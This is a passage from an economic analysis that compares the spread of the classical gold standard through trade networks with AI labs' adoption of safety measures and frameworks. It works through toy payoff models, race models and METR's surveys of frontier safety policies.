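The calculation uses Flandreau's model, in which *g* is gold's share of all the world's gold and silver, valued at the French ratio. Gold countries hold a share *a* of this total as gold, and silver countries hold a share *b* as silver. The bimetallic countries, mainly France, hold the rest. They have some of each metal only if *g* is greater than *a* and less than 1 − *b*, and gold's share of their coin is (*g* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*).

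When a country switches from silver to gold, *a* rises and *b* falls by the same amount. If its coin equals 31 percent of the bimetallic countries' coin, as Germany's did, gold's share of their coin falls by 31 percentage points. France can hold the ratio at 15.5 until it runs out of gold to give up.

Flandreau had tested only Germany's reform, while Meissner added those of Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. He also used different estimates of the world's gold and silver. In his figures, gold made up about 44 percent of their combined value in 1873, compared with about 57 percent in Flandreau's, so France would have run out of gold much sooner. Meissner concluded that bimetallism would have been unviable by 1875, which would have left France roughly two years to reconsider, and that the American return to gold in 1879 would have made it impossible to sustain.

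Wiegand objects that Meissner changed the figures for the world's gold and silver but kept the values of *a* and *b* that Flandreau had estimated from other figures. The combination implies that the bimetallic countries had almost no gold coin in the late 1860s, although gold made up nearly 90 percent of the coin in France at the time. This is a serious problem, because a model so inaccurate for the 1860s is a poor guide to when the gold would have run out in the 1870s.

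Wiegand then re-estimated the model and simulated the same reforms. In the simulation, gold fell from 87 percent of French coin to 56 percent after Germany's switch, to 49 percent after the Dutch one and to 37 percent after the American return to gold. France could therefore have kept bimetallism going on its own throughout the 1870s. But in the 1880s it would have used mainly silver, while Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States used only gold. Wiegand doubts that France would have put up with this for long.

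Wiegand has the better argument about whether France would have run out of gold by 1875. Yet Meissner's date is close to when people stopped expecting a return to the old system. The gap between the Indian bonds began to widen at the end of 1874, the Dutch authorised gold coinage in 1875, and France closed its mint to silver in 1876. Going back was still physically possible, but France would have had to reopen its mint while Germany still had silver to sell and no other large country was willing to share the burden. International conferences in 1878 and 1881 failed to agree on a way to restore silver's role, and Germany refused to attend the first.

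## How much of the spread do trade networks and economic size explain?

Most of the leading economies of western Europe had moved to gold by 1878, seven years after Germany began its reform. Russia and Japan joined only in 1897, and Spain and China never did. Economists have used these differences in timing to test why countries adopted gold. If countries adopted it because their trading partners already used it, those that traded most with gold users should have joined first.

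### Meissner's study of adoption dates

*A New World Order* (Meissner, 2002) tested this with data on 19 countries from 1870 to 1913. It used duration analysis to estimate the chance that a country not yet on gold would adopt it in a given year. The method shows which characteristics sped up or delayed adoption, and it can include countries such as Spain that never adopted gold.

Meissner measured each country's trade with gold users as its exports to and imports from countries then on gold, divided by its GDP. The average was about 18 percent. A country's figure could rise because it traded more with Britain, for instance, or because an existing partner such as Germany switched to gold.

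Countries with more of this trade joined sooner. Each extra percentage point shortened the expected wait after 1870 by about 8 percent, and these reductions compound. The estimated coefficient is −0.087 per point, so an increase of one standard deviation (11.63 points, roughly the typical distance from the average) multiplies the wait by e^(−0.087 × 11.63) = 0.36. The median country joined in 1879, so its wait would shrink from nine years to just over three, and it would join around 1873. Meissner gives the reduction as nearly 92 percent, which would mean joining around 1871, but his own coefficient implies about 64 percent, which is still a large effect.

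The network argument also implies that heavy trade with silver users should have kept a country on silver, but Meissner found no clear evidence that it did.

Meissner also replaced actual trade with the amount that population, distance and shared borders would predict, to check whether some third factor was driving both trade and the choice of currency. The estimated effect of trade fell by more than half, and what remained could easily have been due to chance. He attributes this to the method being less precise, which is reasonable with only about 140 complete country-years of data, but the size of the trade effect is still poorly known.

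A government that wanted to adopt the gold standard also had to be able to redeem its notes in gold. Meissner measured this ability by comparing each country's gold reserves with its notes in circulation. Ten extra percentage points of gold backing cut the expected wait before adoption by slightly more than half. Meissner notes that some of this may be reverse causation, since a government planning to join would build up its gold first.

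Argentina and Brazil show how weak backing could delay a country's move to gold. In the 1880s both had poorly regulated banks and cash-strapped governments that interfered with them. Credit grew too fast, leading to crisis. Both then needed years of austerity, bank reform and debt renegotiation before they could credibly promise to pay in gold.

Countries that already redeemed their notes in metal in 1870 had a median adoption date of 1875, compared with 1896 for countries on paper money. Meissner also concludes that heavy public debt delayed adoption, but this result appears only when he leaves gold reserves, deficits and income out of the model.

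### Two later studies

Heavy trade with gold countries may have led a country to adopt gold, but adopting gold may also have increased that trade. There is good evidence that it did. Meissner (2015), in *New Perspectives on the First Wave of Globalization*, estimates that two countries traded about 15 percent more when both were on gold. Estevadeordal, Frantz and Taylor (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of World Trade, 1870−1939*, name the gold standard and cheaper transport as the main forces behind the growth of trade before 1913.

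Esteves and Ploeckl, in *Gold and Trade*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2017 conference, tried to estimate both how trade affected countries' choice of currency and how that choice affected trade. They covered 42 independent states from 1850 to 1913 and ranked four kinds of money by how stable an exchange rate each tended to give, from paper at the bottom through silver and bimetallism to gold. In a computer simulation, countries got repeated chances to change their trading links or their currency. The researchers adjusted the strength of each influence until the simulated history resembled the real one.

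They found that the odds of a country moving up a rank were about 25 percent higher for each rank its trading partners stood higher. This supports Meissner, although the estimate is barely statistically significant. They found no sign that sharing a standard created new trading links, and countries on the same standard were 44 percent less likely to start trading. But the model includes only whether two countries traded, not how much, so it could easily miss growth in existing trade. The researchers call the work early-stage.

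Kramer and Milionis (2018), in *Democratic Constraints and Adherence to the Classical Gold Standard*, found less support for the trade explanation. They examined whether each of 30 countries was on gold in a given year, controlling for whether it had been on gold the year before. They also controlled for the decade, so that changes affecting all countries in the 1870s, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of trade. Countries that did more of their trade with gold users were somewhat more likely to be on gold, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Income, war and domestic politics had clearer effects.

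This weakens the case that trade helped spread the gold standard, but doesn't refute it. If Germany's switch did lead its trading partners to adopt gold in the 1870s, controlling for the decade would hide part of that effect.

### Other reasons to adopt gold

Income predicts adoption more consistently than trade does. Meissner estimates that a country whose income was one standard deviation higher joined the gold standard almost seven years sooner, and in Esteves and Ploeckl's model a similar difference doubled the odds of moving up a rank. Kramer and Milionis found that income mattered more than anything except a country's status the year before. Richer countries made larger payments, for which gold was more convenient than silver. But they also tended to have sounder banks and public finances, and the studies cannot fully separate these advantages.

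Countries may also have adopted gold to borrow more cheaply abroad. In 1996 the economists Michael Bordo and Hugh Rockoff argued that adopting gold worked as a "good housekeeping seal of approval", after the label an American magazine gives to household products it has tested. A government on gold could not freely print money to cover its deficits, so lenders had less reason to fear repayment in a depreciated currency and would accept lower interest.

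Meissner tested this using the gap between each country's bond yields and Britain's. For a given deficit, countries that paid more to borrow tended to join sooner, as one would expect if they hoped for cheaper loans. In the 2002 version of the study, the result was weak and lost statistical significance when he added more variables. The published version, *A new world order* (Meissner 2005), still lists borrowing costs among the main explanations.

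Esteves and Ploeckl say later research has "severely qualified" the link between adopting gold and getting cheaper loans. *Why Did Countries Adopt the Gold Standard?*, a study of Japan, finds little evidence that joining made lenders see the country as less risky, or that investors expected the government's borrowing rates to fall dramatically. Yet Count Matsukata, who led the Japanese reform, had given cheaper loans as one of his reasons. Governments may have adopted gold partly for a benefit that turned out to be smaller than they expected.

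Domestic interests could also have mattered. Falling prices made debts harder to repay, so farmers who owed money had reason to oppose gold. But Meissner found no sign that countries with larger farm sectors joined later. Kramer and Milionis found that more democratic countries were less likely to be on gold. In their main model, a one-standard-deviation increase in a country's democracy score lowered the probability by about 7 percent, mostly because of greater political competition. They argue that the benefits of gold went mainly to governments and to people in trade and finance, while a much larger share of the population bore the costs.

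Some governments may have adopted gold only because the most powerful countries used it. Meissner tested for imitation by adding the number of countries on gold to his model and found no separate effect. However, Esteves and Ploeckl found a general trend towards gold that trading partners' choices did not explain. Imitation could account for it, but so could anything else that pushed all countries towards gold.

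Meissner found that countries with more volatile exchange rates did not join the gold standard sooner, which does not fit the usual account of why countries wanted gold. His explanation is that traders cared more about the routine cost of dealing between two standards than about how much exchange rates moved. While the United States was on paper money, for example, an exporter expecting payment in pounds could borrow gold and sell it at once for paper dollars. If the paper dollar then rose, the pounds would bring in fewer dollars, but the exporter would also need fewer to repay the gold. This removed most of the risk, but it took time, and the exporter had to pay interest and brokers' fees however much the exchange rate moved.

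### What late adopters and holdouts gained or lost

Staying off gold had advantages. Between 1873 and 1896 prices fell in the gold countries because their economies were growing faster than the supply of gold. Countries on silver largely avoided this, and as silver lost value their exports became cheaper for customers on gold. The disadvantage was uncertainty about exchange rates. Esteves and Ploeckl show that silver currencies became much more volatile against the pound from the early 1870s, with especially large movements in 1890, 1893 and 1897.

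Austria-Hungary probably lost little by waiting. Officer dates its gold standard from 1892, but Meissner does not count it as having joined, because it never made its notes legally redeemable in gold. Its central bank kept the exchange rate fairly stable from about 1896 by exchanging notes when it chose to, without a binding promise. Still, one Austrian commentator of the 1890s thought western Europe had already made the decision for Austria-Hungary, because "he who would have dealings with others must speak their language".

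Russia was on paper money until 1897. Its officials wanted cheaper foreign loans, and the historian Olga Crisp argued that they got them in Paris. If so, Russia had paid more interest by waiting. But it joined the gold standard by setting a lower gold value for the rouble and redeeming notes at that rate, which was easier than bringing the currency back to its old value, as the United States had taken nearly 14 years to do with its paper dollar.

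Japan moved from paper to silver in the 1880s and to gold in 1897. According to the study of this switch, silver increased Japan's exports to its regional trading partners, and gold later increased exports again by lowering transaction costs and opening up more of world trade. But part of the second increase came from the exchange rate rather than the shared standard. Gold lost value against silver after the switch, which made Japanese goods cheaper in silver countries.

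In 1898 India adopted a version of the gold standard in which the authorities exchanged rupees for British pounds rather than for gold. Waiting had been expensive for its government, which owed part of its debt in pounds and needed more rupees to pay the interest whenever the price of silver fell. But Britain governed India, so the timing of the change is weak evidence of what countries freely chose.

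That lack of choice makes colonies useful for studying the effects of the gold standard, since they did not adopt it expecting more trade. Esteves and Ploeckl describe work by Mitchener and Voth, who found that trade rose substantially in Asian colonies whose rulers moved them to gold.

Spain abandoned bimetallism in 1883 but never adopted the gold standard. Wars and deficits had pushed it onto paper money, which gave the government more freedom to finance itself, but Spain also had a burst of inflation in 1898. By then it had trade reasons to adopt gold. Meissner's model still predicts no early switch, because Spain's trade with gold users and its finances changed little after 1900.

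China stayed on silver. An American commission argued in 1904 that gold would increase China's foreign trade and attract capital, citing the growth of trade in Russia and Japan after they switched. On silver, China accepted unstable exchange rates with most of its potential customers, but it avoided the cost of acquiring reserves and reforming its currency. In the Philippines in 1903, currency reform had meant rebuilding the monetary system.

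The four countries that moved to gold in the 1890s had more trading partners on gold than they would have had in 1875. Meissner notes that falling prices, a drawback of the gold standard, had also become less of a concern by the end of the decade because of new gold discoveries and the growing use of foreign currency in place of gold reserves. Either the additional partners or the reduced concern about falling prices could explain why these countries joined when they did.

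### Economic size and the price of silver

Meissner's trade measure already gives large economies more weight, because they buy and sell more. He also tested whether the size of the gold group had any further effect, using the share of population living in countries on gold, and found that it did not. Esteves and Ploeckl's model cannot test size properly. It counts a trading link whenever one country sends at least 0.5 percent of its exports to another, so a customer that buys half of a country's exports has no more influence in the model than one that buys 1 percent.

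A large economy could also affect countries that traded little with it. Silver's price fell after Germany and France moved away from silver, which reduced the value of the silver held even by countries that traded little with either. No small country could have caused that fall. This is the best reason to think that size mattered separately from trade, but it comes from the history of the silver market, not from the statistical studies. New mines were also pushing the price down, and none of the three studies separates the effect of the mines from that of governments leaving silver.

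Esteves and Ploeckl included the market price of gold in terms of silver and detected no effect on countries' choices of standard. This is weak evidence against the silver explanation. All countries faced the same price in any given year, so the data contained few different prices.

Morys (2012) argues in *The emergence of the Classical Gold Standard* that the international gold standard was already imminent in the late 1860s, because silver had become scarce in the bimetallic countries, many people distrusted bimetallism, and gold coins held more value in less space. On this view, it mattered little which country moved first. Yields on Indian bonds suggest that investors at the time did not expect the change.

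### Influence or a shared shock?

Suppose new mines had pushed down the price of silver, and every government had switched from silver to gold for that reason alone. As each one switched, the others' trade with gold users would have risen, because some of their existing partners were now on gold. In a statistical model, gold adoption would rise with this trade, even though no country had responded to another's choice.

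Meissner's study is open to this problem because its main result comes from changes over time. He found no relationship when he compared countries by their averages over the whole period. His check using distance and borders does not solve the problem, because a country's average distance from gold users, and whether it borders one, also change when its neighbours switch.

Esteves and Ploeckl acknowledge that a common shock could explain why so many European countries joined the gold standard within a few years of each other. Their method assumes that countries never coordinate their decisions, but Denmark, Norway and Sweden coordinated theirs at a meeting in 1872. By moving together, they kept the benefits of sharing a standard with each other.

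Better evidence that trade had an influence comes from before the price of silver fell. Meissner cites a French survey of 1868 in which merchants trading with England preferred gold. The east and south of France, which traded more with the German states, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Asia, apparently preferred silver. These people lived under the same government and faced the same price of silver, so their different trading partners are the most likely reason they disagreed. Together with what delegates said at the Paris conference a year earlier, the survey is good evidence that trade shaped which standard people wanted, but it cannot show how much sooner trade made governments act.

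Trade may also have spread costly standards. Meissner reports that countries that traded heavily with each other were more likely to adopt each other's labour standards, at a time when governments were introducing child labour laws and limits on working hours. These rules could raise employers' costs, and Bismarck worried about their effect on German producers. Adopting such rules resembles an AI lab's decision about a safety measure more than choosing a currency does. But close trading partners often had similar industries and political pressures, so they might have passed similar laws without influencing each other.

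## How does adopting a safety standard differ from joining a currency standard?

A country that limits working hours still bears the cost after its trading partners pass the same law, though it no longer has the disadvantage of acting alone. A country that moved to gold, by contrast, benefited from its partners also being on gold. Two small models, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, illustrate how much this difference matters.

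### A country choosing gold

Let *s* be the share of a country's trade that it does with gold users, and suppose it does the rest with silver users. Let *a* be the value to the country of steady exchange rates on all its trade. If it moves from silver to gold, it gains *as* from steady rates with gold users and loses *a*(1 − *s*) from giving up steady rates with silver users, for a net gain of *a*(2*s* − 1). It also pays *k* to replace its coins and build up a gold reserve, so its gain from joining is *a*(2*s* − 1) − *k*.

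With *a* = 4 and *k* = 1, the country joins once *s* exceeds 0.625. At *s* = 0.5, the gains and losses on trade cancel out, and switching would leave it worse off by 1. If a neighbour that accounts for a fifth of the country's trade then moves to gold, *s* rises to 0.7 and switching is worth 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, so the country follows. A neighbour with 2 percent of its trade would not have changed its decision. The country's own switch raises *s* for its other partners and may take some of them past 0.625 too, without anyone having to pressure them.

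The same numbers produce lock-in. A country already on gold would have to pay *k* again to return to silver, so it switches only if *a*(1 − 2*s*) exceeds *k*, which requires *s* to be below 0.375. When *s* is between 0.375 and 0.625, a country keeps whichever metal it has. Two countries with identical trade could therefore stay on different standards for decades because they started on different ones.

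The formula assumes that trade with silver users discourages a country from adopting gold as strongly as trade with gold users encourages it. Meissner's study of adoption dates found no clear evidence that trade with silver users had this effect, so the real threshold may have been lower.

Economists worked out the general theory of network effects in the 1980s. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) points out that the effects can be indirect. Developers write more software for a computer that more people own, and a car is easier to get repaired if its brand is common.

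Buyers of such goods have to guess how many others will buy. Katz and Shapiro show that the same costs and tastes can therefore lead to several outcomes. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. Switzerland was in a similar position in 1867. According to Esteves and Ploeckl, its delegate in Paris said that the country preferred gold but that its decision depended on France.

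Chance can determine which option wins. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models people choosing one after another between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose someone who prefers A gets a benefit of 10 from A and 6 from B, plus 1 for each person who has already adopted the technology they choose. If a run of B's supporters happens to put B more than 4 adopters ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, and A never recovers. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), concludes that the winner need not be the better technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

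Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, point out that the first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so a better standard may fail to spread, which they call "excess inertia". But switching also leaves the remaining users with fewer others to be compatible with, and because those who switch don't bear that loss, a change can also happen too fast. Something of both happened in Europe, where governments waited in the 1860s and then sold silver in the 1870s at the expense of those still holding it.

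### A lab choosing a safety measure

A safety measure uses a lab's computing power and staff time and delays its work, however many rivals adopt it. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 is one example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between countries, treats safety as a tax on capability for the same reason.

Call this cost *c*. The lab also loses business to rivals that skip the measure. It loses *L* if all of them skip it, and *L*(1 − *m*) if a share *m* of them follow it. Let *P* be the penalty that customers, regulators or other outsiders impose on a lab that refuses. The lab follows if *P* exceeds *c* + *L*(1 − *m*).

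With *c* = 2 and *L* = 6, the lab's gain or loss from following is:

| Penalty for refusing | No rivals follow | Half follow | All follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −5 | −2 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| 9 | +1 | +4 | +7 |

Without a penalty, the lab never adopts the measure, because doing so would leave it 2 worse off even when every rival has done the same. By contrast, a country whose partners are all on gold gains 4 − 1 = 3 by joining them, even without a penalty.

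At a penalty of 5 there is a tipping point, and the lab adopts the measure once more than half its rivals have. At 9 it adopts the measure even if no rival has. With these numbers, one lab's example can start a chain of adoption only if the penalty is between 2 and 8. Below 2, the measure isn't worthwhile even if every rival adopts it, and above 8, labs would adopt it without a leader. A leader might also raise the penalty itself, if its example led customers or regulators to expect more of other labs.

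Size can matter here much as it did for gold. If rivals differ in size, *m* should weight each one by how much of the business at risk it could take. A leader that could take 60 percent of that business would be enough to get a lab facing a penalty of 5 to adopt the standard.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, treats the choice as a collective action problem. Every company would prefer that all of them take care, but each expects to do better by taking less care itself. The paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a large loss if everyone cheats. In the model above, trust corresponds to a lab's estimate of *m*, and *L* is a large part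 of the loss from cooperating alone.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain from being early to market too, don't keep cutting safety to beat each other. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive to sell, which means that *P* is already high in the model.

*L* may be smaller than AI companies fear. Askell and colleagues note that being first isn't always an advantage, because a later company can learn from the leader's research and the market's response. If *L* were 1 instead of 6, any penalty above 3 would be enough to make a lab act alone.

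### What a lab gains by undercutting

A lab that skips a measure while its rivals carry it out can also take business from them. This gain is *g* if all its rivals comply and *gm* if a share *m* of them do. With this gain included, the lab adopts the measure only if *P* exceeds *c* + *L*(1 − *m*) + *gm*.

Suppose *g* is 3, half of *L*. The penalty needed to persuade a lab still falls from 8 as rivals comply, but only to 5 instead of 2. A penalty of 6, which would have worked once a third of the rivals complied, now works only once two-thirds do.

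If *g* is 6, equal to *L*, the required penalty is 8 however many rivals comply, so there is no tipping point. Labs comply only if the penalty is above 8, and a leader's example changes nothing unless it affects the penalty. If *g* is 9, each new adopter makes refusing more profitable for the rest, so the required penalty rises from 8 to 11 as rivals comply. A penalty of 9 would then be enough to make a lab comply only while fewer than a third of its rivals did.

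*g* could plausibly equal *L*. Suppose that whenever one lab has the measure and another doesn't, the first loses business worth 2 to the second. A lab with three rivals then loses 6 by complying alone and gains 6 by refusing alone. The gain would be smaller if the lone refuser lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted to switch, and larger if it could charge more as the only source of an unrestricted model.

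Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, drew the same distinction for either-or choices in general. The advantage of staying out of a cooperative group sometimes shrinks as the group grows, so that a smaller penalty will hold it together, but in other cases the advantage grows. Heal and Kunreuther show that a group can be tipped from a bad outcome to a better one when people's choices reinforce each other. For a safety measure, that requires *g* to be smaller than *L*.

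One recent model of AI competition implies the opposite. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab's chance of winning a commercial prize depends on how early it reaches a very advanced AI compared with its rivals. Three labs that are level each have a one-in-three chance. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance, and by the same formula a lab that is a year behind them has about 17 percent. If a safety measure delayed each lab that adopted it by a year, the only lab to skip it would gain 22 percentage points, while the only lab to adopt it would lose 16. On these odds alone, a lab gains more by refusing as more of its rivals comply.

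Countries that stayed on silver had only a weak equivalent of this advantage. Their exports were cheaper, but their exchange rates were less predictable, and more of their trade was exposed to that risk as more of their customers moved to gold.

### Races

Most formal work on AI competition assumes a race in which caution slows a lab down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a team that wins with safety at 0.5 has an even chance of causing one.

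Suppose a team doesn't know its own skill or anyone else's. If it takes slightly fewer precautions, it becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These two effects balance when safety equals the range of possible skill divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that succeeds. An enmity of 1 means it minds this as much as a disaster.

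If the range of skill and the enmity are both 1, teams in a two-team race each choose a safety level of 0.5. In a five-team race, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is halved, teams in the two-team race choose full safety, but those in the five-team race still choose only 0.4. Each team takes more risk than it would without competitors, even though a disaster would harm them all.

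Experiments with simplified races suggest that players respond to what their rivals do. In a game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, over a race that lasts nine rounds on average. An unsafe move always brings a higher payoff in that round but raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a rival's previous move strongly predicted whether a player would move unsafely, while the player's own previous move had almost no predictive value in the simpler version of the analysis.

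This fits the idea that labs match each other's behavior. A leader's caution could spread, but so could one lab's shortcut, because a rival's unsafe move encourages unsafe moves in return.

### When a disaster would hit every lab

An accident at one lab could harm them all, for instance by turning the public against AI. The two models at the start of this section leave out this shared risk, which gives labs a common interest.

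Suppose there are four labs, and each one that adopts a safety measure reduces every lab's expected losses from accidents by 1. The measure costs each adopter 2, and outsiders don't penalize labs that go without it. If all four adopt it, each gains 4 − 2 = 2. But if one lab then drops the measure, it saves 2 and its expected losses rise by only 1, so it comes out ahead even if it takes no business from the others.

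A smaller group can't gain from the measure either. With *L* = 6, three labs that adopt it together each gain 3 from lower risk, pay 2 for the measure and lose 2 in business to the fourth, so each is worse off by 1. In this example, the smallest coalition that can gain by cooperating, to use Schelling's term, is all four labs. He gives whaling as a case in which the number of outsiders is decisive. If enough ships hunt without limit, the ships that limit their catch won't gain by it, however many of them there are.

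Shared danger can restrain competitors who care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The firms race when the risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern is possible, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as it does for the buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model.

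Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both kept pace with safety research, and that racing carries a constant risk of disaster. If that risk is above 5 percent a year, both firms are better off holding back together. Whether they do so also depends on what either could gain by getting ahead alone.

Gan's model is less encouraging. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any lab destroys the prize for all of them. With three labs, each puts half its computing into making its models more capable, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If one lab cuts that share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the chance of disaster falls to 57 percent. If all three cut their shares almost to zero, it would fall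 to 6 percent.

Gan explains why labs race by comparing what a lab and the industry each gain from an extra month of delay. The industry would accept the delay if it reduced the total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.25 percentage points. A single lab would want a reduction of 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger it adds and would lose ground to its rivals by waiting.

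These are scenario figures, not estimates. Gan takes the 75 percent from a published scenario and sets the strength of competition so that labs choose to spend half their computing on research. With a starting risk of 25 percent, racing adds 21 percentage points to the chance of disaster instead of 69. Gan's labs also set their research shares only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, which helps explain why restraint can survive in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's.

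Gan's model also shows how a safety standard could spread and still achieve less than people expected. If all three labs raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing, they feel able to go faster, and the share they spend on capabilities rises from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of disaster falls only to about 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on speed. Six AI and chip companies agreed in that accord, in September 2026, to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on how fast they develop. Labs might match a rival's safeguards and compete harder on whatever those safeguards don't cover.

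### Measures that labs would want anyway

Some safety measures benefit the lab that adopts them. For example, better security makes an AI system harder to steal, and more reliable behaviour makes it easier to sell. These benefits lower *c* in the model and may even make it negative.

In Schelling's example of hockey helmets, professional players in 1969 had good reason to want helmets after a stick injured Teddy Green's brain, but many believed that wearing one would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league required them.

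Suppose wearing a helmet has a benefit of 1 to the player, so that *c* = −1, but being the only one to wear it brings a disadvantage of 6. With no penalty and no gain from undercutting, the player wears a helmet once more than five-sixths of the others do. This kind of safety measure most resembles gold, because it benefits whoever adopts it but is worth adopting only once enough others have.

If the benefit is larger than the business at risk, the measure spreads without a tipping point. But the lab may then prefer that nobody copy it. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with strong reputations or large networks tend to oppose making their products compatible with smaller rivals' products, because the rivals would share the advantage. A lab that wins customers by being safer than others could have the same reason to keep its methods to itself.

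The cost of a measure can also fall as more labs adopt it. The technologies in Arthur's model improve with use, and safety tests or monitoring tools might too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that labs should coordinate their safety research, which would spread the cost. But a lab still has no reason to follow unless cheaper tools bring *c* below zero or it faces a penalty for not following.

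### A few labs that can respond to each other

Dozens of countries had to choose a monetary standard, but only a handful of labs compete at the frontier, so the share *m* moves in large steps. For a lab with three rivals, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

This gives a leader more influence. If we again use *c* = 2 and *L* = 6, ignore the gain from undercutting, and set the penalty at 7, a lab that adopts the standard alone loses 1. But its move brings *m* to a third for each of the other three labs, which lowers their cost of following to 6. That is less than the penalty, so they follow, and the leader then gains 5. A lab that foresees this may be willing to go first at a loss, which it would never do if it took its rivals' behaviour as fixed. If the penalty is only 5, a lab won't adopt until two of its three rivals have, so a single leader gets no followers and loses 3.

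Labs also compete with the same rivals year after year. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is easier in repeated dealings, because a company can build trust early and has to consider retaliation later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of a future race can also keep firms from speeding up now. Such threats work only if firms can tell what their rivals are doing.

### Conduct that rivals can't see

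Anyone with a balance and some acid could check whether a coin contained the right amount of gold. A lab's conduct is harder to check, because much of it concerns models the lab hasn't released, and outsiders may not know which tests it ran or what it did about the results. Askell and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly, which leaves others without a clear violation to respond to.

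The simplest way to add this to the model is to multiply the penalty by the chance that anyone notices a breach. If detection is certain, a penalty of 9 is enough to make a lab comply even when none of its rivals do. If outsiders notice half of all breaches, the expected penalty is 4.5, and the lab complies only once about 58 percent of its rivals do. If they notice one in five, the expected penalty is 1.8, which is less than the cost of the measure, so the lab never complies.

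Theorists disagree about whether openness helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is. With two teams, full enmity and a skill range of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking away becomes more attractive.

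The difference comes from what the teams can do with the information. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to beat it. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model can slow down again if they see their rival doing so. AI labs make such choices repeatedly, which favours the newer model, but only for information that arrives in time to act on. For a safety standard, the most helpful information would be whether labs are carrying out their safeguards, which they could disclose without revealing how capable their models are.

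Outsiders can see an AI lab's announcements more easily than its conduct. In hockey, conduct was easy to check. After Green's injury, another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet, and Schelling remarks that television viewers in Boston could see that he didn't. Publishing a safety framework also costs little. If it costs 0.5 and loses no customers, any penalty above 0.5 for not publishing is enough to make a lab publish. Delaying a major training run could cost far more and be difficult for outsiders to confirm. Safety frameworks should therefore spread sooner and further than the binding commitments in them.

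## Have other AI labs copied the first safety framework?

Other labs have copied the idea of a safety framework and much of its structure, but fewer have promised to stop training or hold back a model. Twelve companies had published a framework within eighteen months of Anthropic's first one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back even if its rivals did not.

### From one framework to twelve

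Anthropic was the first lab to publish a safety framework, using a concept METR had introduced in 2023. Anthropic dates version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023, and METR describes this first policy as a pilot. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind came next with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's first survey of these policies, in August 2024, covered three.

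By then governments were involved, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. In March 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. It counted twelve again in December, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. So more than a year and a half after the summit, at least eight of the twenty companies had not published the framework they promised.

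The twelve include companies from South Korea (Naver), the United Arab Emirates (G42) and Canada (Cohere), but none from China. A lab that adopted a costly safeguard because its American rivals had done so would still face competitors with no published framework.

A higher count today would be weaker evidence of copying, because California now requires large developers to publish a framework. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions.

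### Which parts spread

In its December 2025 survey, METR divided the frameworks into nine parts and recorded which companies had each:

| Part of the framework | Companies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
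| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
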